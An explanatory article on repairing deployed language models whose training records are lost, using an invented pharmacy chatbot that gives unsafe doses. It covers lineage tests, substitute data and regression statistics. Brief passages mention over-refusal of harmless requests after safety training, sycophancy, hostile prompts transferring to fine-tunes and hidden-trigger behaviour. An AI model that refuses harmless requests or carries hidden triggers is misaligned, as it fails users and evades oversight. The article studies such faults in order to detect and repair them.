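# Repairing deployed AI models after their training data, code or developers are gone

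## What is lost when a model's training records disappear

Repairing an AI model without its training records means correcting a fault in a model already in use when its training data, code or developers are out of reach. These records, called the model's training provenance, also include its settings and earlier saved versions. The operator is the person or firm that runs the model now, whether or not they trained it. A repair is any change meant to remove the fault from the model or the system around it. Most research on such repairs concerns open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, usually without access to the material used to train them.

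### Weights and where they come from

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. A model with seven billion weights, a modest size by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A separate component, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number. The program uses those numbers and the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

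Nobody writes the weights. Pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, starts from random values and runs through an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens. At each position the program compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss L, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Every weight w then shifts slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss:

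w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but is not yet suited to answering customers politely. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as thousands of customer questions with good answers. Safety training is fine-tuning aimed at conduct, using examples or ratings that favour refusing dangerous requests and taking care where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

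A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during training. A fine-tune starts from a checkpoint called its base model. People often fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, so a model can have a long lineage.

Some fine-tunes leave the base weights unchanged and put everything new in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 8, and A is 8 by 4,096, then the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of W's 16.8 million. While the adapter is in its own file, an operator can detach it to restore the base model. If someone added BA into W and saved only the sum, the operator can't recover W from that file alone.

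### Why there is no faulty line to find

In an invented example, an online pharmacy runs a customer-service model with 7 billion weights. The contractor that fine-tuned it some years ago has since closed, and only the weights and the tokeniser survive. The model handles orders, refunds and delivery questions well, but it gives unsafe advice on medicine doses. It may tell a parent to give a feverish toddler the adult dose.

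In ordinary software, an engineer would look for the instruction that produced the wrong number. An AI model runs the same operations for good answers and bad ones, and the difference lies in the weights. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between code dependencies, which contain explicit human logic, and pre-trained models, whose behaviour comes from data and optimisation. A single training example can change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and each weight contributes to answers on many unrelated subjects. A weight's position in the file has no fixed meaning either. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that a network still computes exactly the same function when the neurons in a hidden layer are reordered, even though its weights are then stored in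 a different order.

In a model, the closest equivalent to a faulty line of code is a faulty training example. If the pharmacy's engineers had the fine-tuning data, they could search it for dose questions, correct any bad answers and run the fine-tune again. They might still find nothing, because the advice could come from pretraining text or from the lack of any examples about children. Without the data, they cannot tell which of these is the cause. Researchers can sometimes trace a fact to a few layers of the network, which helps them change it but does not show how the model learned it.

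### Which losses hinder which repairs

Repairs fall into four groups. Model editing computes a small, targeted change to the weights without an ordinary training run. A fine-tuning patch comes from training the model further on examples of the right behaviour, and is stored in the weights, in an adapter or in a learned prefix (extra numbers placed ahead of the input). A wrapper leaves the weights alone and changes what the model receives or what users see, for instance by sending every dose question to a pharmacist. In a replacement, the operator stops using the faulty weights and either trains the model again, copies its useful behaviour into a new one or switches to another model. Unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or data, is a goal that operators mostly pursue through editing and further training.

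Records rarely disappear all at once. A repository on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, can hold model files, configuration files, a tokeniser, evaluation results and a model card, which is a page describing the model (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). It typically holds a reference to the training data rather than the data itself, and that reference is of little use if the data it points to is no longer available.

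| Missing record | Repairs it hinders most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Retraining from scratch; unlearning of particular documents | The operator cannot rebuild the base model, or check whether a document was in the training text |
| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning patches; repeating the fine-tune on a new base model | There are no old examples to correct, or to mix in so that a patch does not wear away existing skills |
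| Code and settings | Retraining; fine-tuning patches | The operator has to rediscover the learning rate, the data filters and the expected prompt format by trial |
| Earlier checkpoints | Rolling back; edits computed from the difference between two checkpoints | There is nothing to return to and nothing to subtract |
| Evaluation results | All four families, at the stage of checking | Old scores and lists of known failures have gone, though the operator can test the surviving model afresh |
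| The developers | All four families, wrappers least | Nobody can explain an odd behaviour or recall which fixes failed before |

These entries are inferred from what each method takes as input, not from experiments. They suggest that losing the pretraining data often matters less than one might expect, since few operators could afford to repeat pretraining anyway. The pharmacy would probably find the contractor's few thousand customer-service examples more useful than the trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

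### How the records go missing

Operators often never had a model's training records in the first place. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that the share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, downloads of open-weight models without such disclosure exceeded those of fully open-source models for the first time. Large developers have also become less transparent. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque areas. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and companies in 2025.

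Developers also delete data. In the best-documented case, OpenAI removed Books1 and Books2, two datasets it had used to train GPT-3, in mid-2022. Lawyers for the Authors Guild say the datasets probably contained more than 100,000 published books. In a March 2024 letter reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright suits, OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the company had not yet located copies. Meanwhile, it was gathering details of their contents in case it needed to offer a substitute. The two researchers who created the datasets had left by then, according to a news summary on Ben's Bites.

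OpenAI (2025) told the court in August 2025 that it had recovered both datasets as used for GPT-3, and that GPT-3.5 had used a subset of them. The evidence suggests that OpenAI either did not keep one employee's original raw download or did not transfer it when the company moved to new storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A well-funded company took up to seventeen months to find training data for its own flagship model, even under pressure from a court. Most operators have neither the staff nor the legal pressure to carry out such a search.

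A dataset can go offline after developers have come to rely on it. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, went offline in 2023 after an anti-piracy group intervened. Meta has admitted training on it. In *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, Van der Sar reports the testimony of a researcher who left Meta in 2023 and says he later deleted his own copy because of the litigation. Meta disputes his account. A smaller developer that recorded the name "Books3" but kept no copy can no longer use that record to retrieve the data.

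The damage is less visible when developers leave, and there is little public evidence about it. One model publisher told Ajibode and colleagues that clear file names made it possible to "stop bugging my coworkers to explain where they stored the latest model weights". Asking coworkers works only while they are still there. When a contractor delivers a weights file and then closes, as the pharmacy's did, the client loses access to all such knowledge.

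Documentation also tends to shrink as models are derived from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. Merged models are harder to trace because they combine the weights of two or more parents and inherit the gaps in each parent's records. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of reusers named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage, while 36.0% of publishers and 24.2% of reusers named overlapping adaptations that they could not disentangle. Secrecy seems to explain little of the missing documentation among ordinary publishers. Roughly two in three said that time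 pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while about one in eight gave proprietary data as a frequent reason.

### How much is missing, and how much of that is lost

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,922,385 models listed there on 8 August 2025 and found that 136,890 of them, or 7.1%, declared a training dataset, while 29.6% declared a base model. These declarations only name a dataset, and the name does not always lead to the data. The paper collected 12,514 distinct dataset references from models that at least one user had "liked" and from those models' ancestors, and matched 10,193 of the references to a dataset on the site. The remaining fifth or so may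 be incomplete names, or may refer to data that is hosted elsewhere or no longer exists.

Sources disagree on how many models lack even a model card. Horwitz and colleagues put it at over 60%, citing earlier papers, but give "over 50%" elsewhere in the same work. Laufer and colleagues fetched the cards themselves and found one for 67.04% of models, which leaves about a third without. The direct count deserves more trust, but a model with a card can still be poorly documented. When Erfan and colleagues ran an automated documentation tool over 97,940 models, nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool may be partly responsible, since several of its fields were empty for every model.

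That study, from July 2026, is still the better guide to models in use, because it kept only those with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of 2,942,466. Of the models it kept, 39.35% declared datasets, 25.40% gave hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and 9.76% had a safety-risk assessment. The contrast with 7.1% makes sense because much of the site consists of abandoned experiments. Of 967,002 repositories at least 180 days old and larger than 300 mebibytes, Wu and colleagues found only 66,909 with two or more likes. The 7.1% figure therefore probably exaggerates the problem for deployed models, but the problem is still serious, since about six in ten of the downloaded models named no data at all.

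Most people who try to fill gaps in a model's records fail. In April and May 2026, Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 publishers of models and 95 developers who reuse them. They found that 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the reusers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people in the full group, so some respondents probably skipped the question. The team had invited more than 2,500 people, and those who answered may care more about documentation than most.

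All these figures measure missing disclosure, which is broader than the loss of records. A publisher who leaves the dataset field blank may still have every file. Jewitt and colleagues describe their own audit as "bounded by disclosure", and the same limit applies to any count based on public pages. The counts also miss some real losses, such as a dataset that disappeared after its publisher declared it, and they exclude models inside companies. No figure seems to exist for deployed models whose records are permanently lost, although EU rules make some allowance for training data that a provider can no longer trace.

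In practice, the distinction matters to an operator only because undisclosed records may turn up if somebody asks for them. The pharmacy has nobody to ask, so although its contractor's files may still be on a drive somewhere, it has to proceed as if they were gone. It might start by comparing its weights with those of public models to find out which base model it has been running.

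## Recovering the model's lineage and building substitute data

The pharmacy's engineers have a weights file and a tokeniser, and they want to change one behaviour without damaging the rest. Before they edit the weights, they should try to recover the base model the contractor started from, then find text to substitute for the contractor's training examples.

The pharmacy can put the same dose questions to the base model and the contractor's fine-tuned model. If the base also recommends adult doses for toddlers, the contractor's model probably inherited the fault. If it doesn't, the fine-tuning either introduced the fault or weakened a safeguard. Subtracting the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows exactly what the contractor's training changed, and some repairs start from that difference. The base's developer may also have published a fix that the pharmacy can adapt, or at least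 a list of known faults. Fine-tuned models tend to inherit such faults. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts tuned on a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

Substitute data matters because most methods that change a model's weights need examples of what the model should keep doing. Several ways of producing those examples also need the base model, which is another reason to look for it first.

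### Finding the base model

A weights file lists the shape of every matrix, from which the engineers can read off the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. Comparing these and the tokeniser with those of public models takes minutes and rules out most candidates. A match is weak evidence of shared lineage, though, because models trained independently can have the same shapes, as OpenLLaMA and Meta's Llama do.

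The next step is to compare the weights themselves. If a and b are the two models' weights written out as long lists, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two models that started from separate random values score close to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves each weight so little that parent and child score close to 1.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turned this comparison into a free tool with a database of 37 base models. The tool checks layer counts and tokenisers, then compares about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix, along with three other signals such as how the spread of the weights varies with depth. For a 7-billion-weight model on Hugging Face, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the whole file and takes roughly two minutes without a graphics processor. It combines the signals into a probability and reports a parent only if that probability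 is at least 0.90. On 13 models whose publishers had documented their origins, it ranked the right parent first every time, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold. The test was small, and Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the perfect score only as "no errors at this scale".

Heavy further training and pruning (cutting parts out of a network to shrink it) are harder cases. Tang, Wu and colleagues (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, 2026) measured how much each lowers the cosine similarity and proposed a more robust measure. They run 200 short texts through both models and record how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state h, using the ratio ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖ and two related quantities. They then compare the two models' patterns layer by layer.

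| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Weight cosine | Layer-change similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 370 million more tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2, 13 billion more | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| CodeLlama, 500 billion more | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Llemma, 700 billion more | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Pruned to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| For comparison: average of unrelated pairs in seven other families | 0.03 | 0.25 |

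The score of 0.51 in the middle column is barely above the cut-off of 0.5 that Tang and colleagues used, but it is far above the 0.03 of unrelated models, so an engineer who knew the background level would still spot the relationship. Only pruning hides the relationship completely. Across 56 models, the layer-change measure classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly, while the plain cosine missed about one related pair in twelve and wrongly linked none.

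Several earlier methods compare models' internal states directly. This is a poor test of shared ancestry because models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways, whether or not they are related. Tang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.69 among seven unrelated models, even after correcting a statistical bias in the usual measure. One earlier method classified every unrelated pair in their test as related.

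If the pharmacy has to defend its conclusion, for instance in a licence dispute, it may want a significance test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden neurons. If two models began from separate random values, neurons in the same position are no more likely to resemble each other than neurons in different positions. The test pairs each neuron with its closest counterpart in the other model and computes an exact p-value from how well the pairing follows the order in the files. A close fit would almost never occur by chance. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, including Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, whose extra training came to more than a third of what Llama 2 received. A second version doesn't give exact p-values, but it works even if the neurons have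 been reordered or the architecture altered. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B came from.

Once the engineers know the base, they can also estimate how heavily the contractor trained it. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares the main directions of two models' weight matrices, which rotate further as training goes on. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a copy fine-tuned on a tenth of the public Alpaca instruction set, 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.814 against Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208 against its official Instruct version. A score near 0.98 would suggest that most of the medical information in the pharmacy's model came from the base. It wouldn't show where the fault came from, since even light training can change how a model answers one kind of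 question.

### Longer family trees and merged parents

The contractor may have started from somebody else's fine-tune, in which case the nearest relative was itself derived from an earlier model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes a way to reconstruct such a lineage by linking models whose weights are close together, then working out which model in each pair is the parent. The method recovered all but one of the links between five successive versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

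It is harder to tell which of two linked models is the parent. In the 25 small trees that Ogawa and colleagues built, the distance between weights recovered every link but not its direction. Their own method instead compares the probabilities that each model assigns to examples from various fine-tuning tasks, since a child inherits its parent's tendency to assign higher probability to the parent's training data. It picked the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with similar examples that the models had never seen. Guessing would give about 17% in most of these trees. An operator without records can expect 56% at best, because the method also assumes that no models are missing from the tree and that someone can list every task involved. For public models, upload dates will often be a better guide to which came first.

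Merged models don't fit a tree, but they do leave a usable trace. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so if x₀ is the shared base, x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidate parents, and y is the merged model, then

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The base has to be subtracted because the parents are almost identical, and a fit cannot distinguish them otherwise. Using only weights sampled from a merged model, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its author had published. The method depends on a complete list of candidate parents. When they left out the true parent of another model, the fit gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry rather than the proportions used in a merge.

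### When weights cannot settle it

Sometimes the candidate base is no longer available to download but a hosting company still runs it, so engineers can only compare its answers with the deployed model's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test measures the deployed model's agreement with a set of control models too. It accepts the candidate only if its agreement rate is higher than every control's by more than chance would explain. On benchmarks covering over 600 models, 90–95% of the parents the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true ones. It can report a relationship that doesn't exist if the controls come from the wrong field, because two independent medical models, for example,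 may agree more with each other than either does with a general-purpose control.

These figures also seem to depend on prompting both models in the same format. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reran the test on 770 pairs, with each model prompted as its publisher recommends, and the test scored 0.556, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With identical raw prompts it scored 0.988. The paper's own test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the base model consistently gets wrong in a way an unrelated model seldom does. It scored 0.967 with mixed formats, and caught 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. But it needs the base model's token probabilities, which a hosting company may not provide. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which the base model saw its training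 examples, so its test works only if the base model's developer kept that record and will share it.

No test on weights can detect distillation. A distilled model learns from another model's answers without inheriting its weights, so Zhu and colleagues count teacher and student as independent. (Benchmarks that list "distilled" models as relatives presumably mean students that began from the same family's weights.) If the contractor had trained a small model on bad dose advice from a larger one, the pharmacy could identify the small model's base and still never learn where the fault came from. The simpler tools can also fail when a model's depth has changed. For example, modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by stretching a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

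### Substitute data from public text and user logs

The easiest substitute is public text. Some weight edits use Wikipedia, for example, to estimate what ordinary input looks like inside the model. For a fine-tuned model, the engineers would rather have text that resembles the missing fine-tuning data, and the base model can help them choose it. For each candidate dataset they calculate

δ = average of (log p_model − log p_base)

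over the tokens of the reference answers, where p is again each model's probability for the correct token. A clearly positive δ means that the fine-tuned model finds the answers more predictable than its base does, which suggests that its developers trained on that dataset or something like it. When Ogawa and colleagues checked this with actual training examples, the sign of δ correctly showed whether a task was in a model's history in 193 of 224 cases.

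With fresh examples from the same sources, δ was still positive for the latest fine-tuning task in 25 of 32 models, but it did no better than chance for earlier tasks in the lineage. The pharmacy might therefore learn that its contractor used something like a public customer-service dataset, but probably not what data went into an earlier fine-tune. Searching public datasets also won't find conversations that the contractor wrote privately.

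A more ambitious method selects text to reproduce the observed change in the weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) start with the base model and its fine-tuned version. They calculate the direction in which training on each document in a large public collection would move the base model's weights, then pick documents whose combined effect resembles the actual change. On a news-classification task, a model trained on these documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the original data.

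The gap between 65% and 80% suggests that engineers shouldn't use just any public text. But the method finds documents similar to the lost examples, not the examples themselves, and it can only find what the collection contains. It is also designed to reproduce the whole weight change, including any faults. If the contractor's data taught the model to give adult doses, a good match may well include documents that teach the same thing. The engineers could search the selected documents for dose advice, which might hint at where the fault came from. They should check the selection before training on it.

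Unlike the other two sources, user logs show what customers ask, in their own words and in realistic proportions. The engineers could sample past conversations, remove names and addresses, and have staff check the answers before using them. But personal details are hard to remove. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined real conversations with OpenAI's models and found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where few people would think to look for it. It also found that software for detecting names and numbers misses sensitive subjects such as drug use. In a pharmacy's logs, almost every conversation about medicines is sensitive in that way. Logs also contain only the questions customers asked, and the logged answers came from the faulty model.

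### Data the model writes itself

A model can also produce its own substitute data. This needs no outside text and raises fewer privacy problems, although a model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training data. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known procedure. A chat model expects its input in a fixed format, with a marker before each user's message. If the engineers supply only that marker, the model continues the text by writing a question that a user might plausibly ask. They feed the question back and record the answer. Xu and colleagues collected 4 million questions and answers from Meta's Llama-3-Instruct this way and kept the best 300,000. A base model fine-tuned on that selection matched Meta's official 8-billion-weight chat model on some tests, although Meta had used over 10 million examples. The procedure depends on knowing the right format,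 which the tokeniser's files often record. If they don't, the documentation of the base model or of a close relative may.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used data written by the model itself to stop it forgetting old skills while it learns new ones. In *Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, they show the base model a few sample tasks and have it write more of the same kind. The newest version of the model then rewrites the answers, and they mix a varied selection into later training. This worked as well as, or better than, mixing in real old data. That is encouraging for operators without records, but the experiments only tested whether skills survived and did not check whether the method removes a known fault.

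The difference matters because self-written data preserves whatever the model already does. Suppose the model answers question x with answer y with probability p_old(y|x), and the engineers train a new version on answers sampled from the old one. The average loss for that question is

L = −Σ_y p_old(y|x) · log p_new(y|x)

This is smallest when p_new equals p_old, so every self-written example pulls the repaired model back towards the old one. The pharmacy wants this for refund questions, but for dose questions it works against the repair. Suppose the training set contains the toddler question four times, three times with a pharmacist's correct answer and once with the old adult dose. The loss is then lowest for a model that gives the adult dose a quarter of the time. Real training won't reproduce that fraction exactly, because the wording of questions varies and training usually stops early,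 but it pushes the model in that direction.

The opposite problem is that substitute data can miss rare behaviour. If the model would write a question about a child's overdose once in every 20,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none, because (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.61. Quality filtering may remove some of the questions that do appear, since odd or badly worded ones look like poor data. The old model might correctly tell the parent to call an ambulance, but if the substitute data has no example of this, the model could lose that behaviour when engineers retrain it to change its dose advice.

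A bigger sample makes gaps less likely but also brings in more wrong answers about doses. The pharmacy would do better to keep the medical questions and have a pharmacist write or check each answer. Deleting every conversation that mentions medicine would also remove the good answers about overdoses, allergies and drug interactions. The pharmacy can let the model write freely about orders, refunds and deliveries, but it should write some examples of rare emergencies by hand. The conversations written by the model will still preserve unnoticed faults, including any behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger, which calls for a separate search.

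## Measuring what a repair breaks

The pharmacy's engineers now have a probable base model and some substitute data, but the contractor's test results were lost with everything else. If a repaired model answers a refund question incorrectly, they can't tell whether the repair caused the mistake or the old model made it too. A regression is something that worked before a repair and fails after it, so finding one requires a record of what worked before. The engineers can still make that record because they have the old model and can run it on as many test questions as they like.

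### Building a baseline from the old model

Before changing the model, the repair team copies its weights and tokeniser to storage that nobody can overwrite. They also record the prompt format, software versions and sampling settings, since any of these can change an answer. Next they put a fixed list of questions to the model, save every reply and have staff mark each one right or wrong. The saved replies are enough for a first comparison with the repaired model, but keeping the old model lets the team run tests later that they hadn't thought of at the start.

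The list needs five sets of questions:

| Test set | Example for the pharmacy | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | "What dose of paracetamol can I give my two-year-old?" | The unsafe advice continues |
| Paraphrases | "toddler burning up, how many of these can she have" | The repair works only for certain wordings |
| Harmless lookalikes | "How many tablets come in the adult pack?" | The repair has spread to safe questions |
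| General ability | Public tests of reading, arithmetic and following instructions | Broad damage |
| The operator's own tasks | Refunds, late parcels, repeat orders | The model no longer does its job |

A repaired model could pass the first two sets by refusing every question that mentions a tablet. The lookalikes detect this over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that could list "the toughest questions in the world" before safety training but declined afterwards. Other kinds of overcorrection need their own lookalikes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes dropping a correct answer because the user objects from correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. Training a model not to give in to objections can make it worse at correcting itself when given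 evidence, and a test that covers only objections would miss this.

A general-knowledge quiz won't measure all of a model's general abilities either. *CapTrack* (2026) examined models after further training in law and medicine, and found that robustness and default behaviours degraded most. The pharmacy's model, for example, might still answer factual questions correctly but stop replying in the format the ordering system requires.

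The engineers also have to keep test questions out of the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that some earlier papers used part of the test set to make the repair they were testing. The study avoided this by using one set of examples for the repair, another for choosing the best version and a third for the final test. Tests of edits to single facts can mislead for other reasons, even when the test data is kept separate.

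### Repair rate and negative flip rate

A negative flip is a single test item that the old model got right and the repaired model gets wrong. Suppose the old model gets 800 of 1,000 items right, and a repair fixes 60 items and breaks 30:

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 770 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. The repair rate is the share of the old model's mistakes that the repair fixes:

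repair rate = items fixed / items wrong before = 60 / 200 = 30%

Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways:

negative flips / all items = 30 / 1,000 = 3.0%

negative flips / items right before = 30 / 800 = 3.75%

A negative flip is an item that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. To turn the number of flips into a rate, *MUSCLE*, by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), divides by all items, as do You and colleagues. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, by Sheng and Lu (2026), divides by the items the older model got right. The choice makes little difference when the older model is accurate and a lot when it is weak. When Sheng and Lu compared the language models Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions, they counted 365 negative flips, which is 29.3% of the 1,245 questions the older model got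 right but 12.2% of all the questions.

Repair rates need the same care. The formula in You et al. divides by all items, but they report a repair rate above 70% for a model that got only 2.1% of items wrong, so they must have divided by only the items the model got wrong, as in the example here.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many correct answers a repair broke. A repair that fixed all 200 mistakes and broke 170 correct answers would also bring the model to 83%. The flip rate is limited too, because it gives a clumsy delivery message and a missed overdose the same weight. The pharmacy should report the rate for each test set separately, and somebody should read the 30 broken answers.

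### Telling a regression from noise

A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next without any change to its weights. If it answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two runs have a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of producing a negative flip, where the first answer is right and the second is wrong. Engineers should therefore run the old model twice and count the flips before comparing it with the repaired model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind.

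They could avoid most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, but a single answer per question is a crude measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each and looked for changes in the success rate too large to be explained by sampling. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. Comparing single temperature-zero answers missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three samples per question would already give a fairly reliable score, and the pharmacy could easily run that many.

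If engineers try several repairs in a row and compare the latest with each question's best score so far, lucky runs will inflate the baseline. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can make a model appear to have forgotten something when it has forgotten nothing. Engineers can avoid this by picking the best version using half the samples and measuring its score on the other half.

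Multiple-choice tests add lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many negative flips would come from guessing alone. With k options per question, and a_old and a_new as the two accuracies, the expected share of all items is

(1 − a_old) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_new)

If the 1,000 items in the example had four options each, this would be 0.20 / 3 × 0.17, or about 1.1%. Guessing could then account for about 11 of the 30 flips. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after the repair are independent.

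Noise affects the overall gain as well. McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models on the same items, ignores every item on which the two models agree. With b items broken and c items fixed, it calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|30 − 60| − 1)² / 90 ≈ 9.3

A value that high would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries if the repair had no net effect. An engineer who compared 80% with 83% as if they came from separate sets of questions would get a probability of about 8%, and might dismiss a real improvement. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired test across 40 pairs of models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that runs such tests on a table of item-by-item results.

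A statistically significant gain does not show whether the 30 broken answers are tolerable. The flip rate is 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%.

### How many questions a rare harm needs

Suppose the repaired model still gives unsafe dose advice once in every hundred dose questions. The chance that n independent questions all get safe answers is (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. For a fault that appears once in a thousand questions, this takes 2,995 questions. An approximation called the rule of three gives the highest fault rate consistent with a test that found no faults. After n safe answers, the true rate could be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. If the pharmacy asks 1,000 dose questions and sees no unsafe answer, the rate could be as high as 0.3%. If customers ask 50,000 dose questions a year, that rate would mean 150 unsafe answers a year.

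These calculations assume that the test questions are independent and resemble what customers ask. A hundred questions in ten wordings each are not a thousand independent questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit when it estimates error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ordinary test sets can give good evidence about common harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

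Questions that target the suspected fault are more informative than additional ordinary ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing procedure draws out the harm 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if the risk is acceptable. One clean run of that procedure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean ordinary prompts when the harm rate is one in a thousand. The pharmacy already knows roughly what triggers its fault, so it can focus its tests on feverish toddlers, missing weights and parents in a hurry. But it can't use the failure rate on those questions to estimate the rate for ordinary customers.

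Repeating a question can also expose a fault that one answer misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour. They then forecast what will happen in use from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

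### What sixteen repair methods broke in image classifiers

The broadest comparison of repair methods, by You and colleagues, appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026. The team collected 36 methods, kept the 16 recent ones they could reproduce, and tested each on five image classifiers. These ranged from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits to a 249-layer one that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Besides accuracy and repair rate, the team measured negative flips, resistance to small image changes designed to cause errors and, for two of the classifiers, fairness between groups. They ran each experiment three times.

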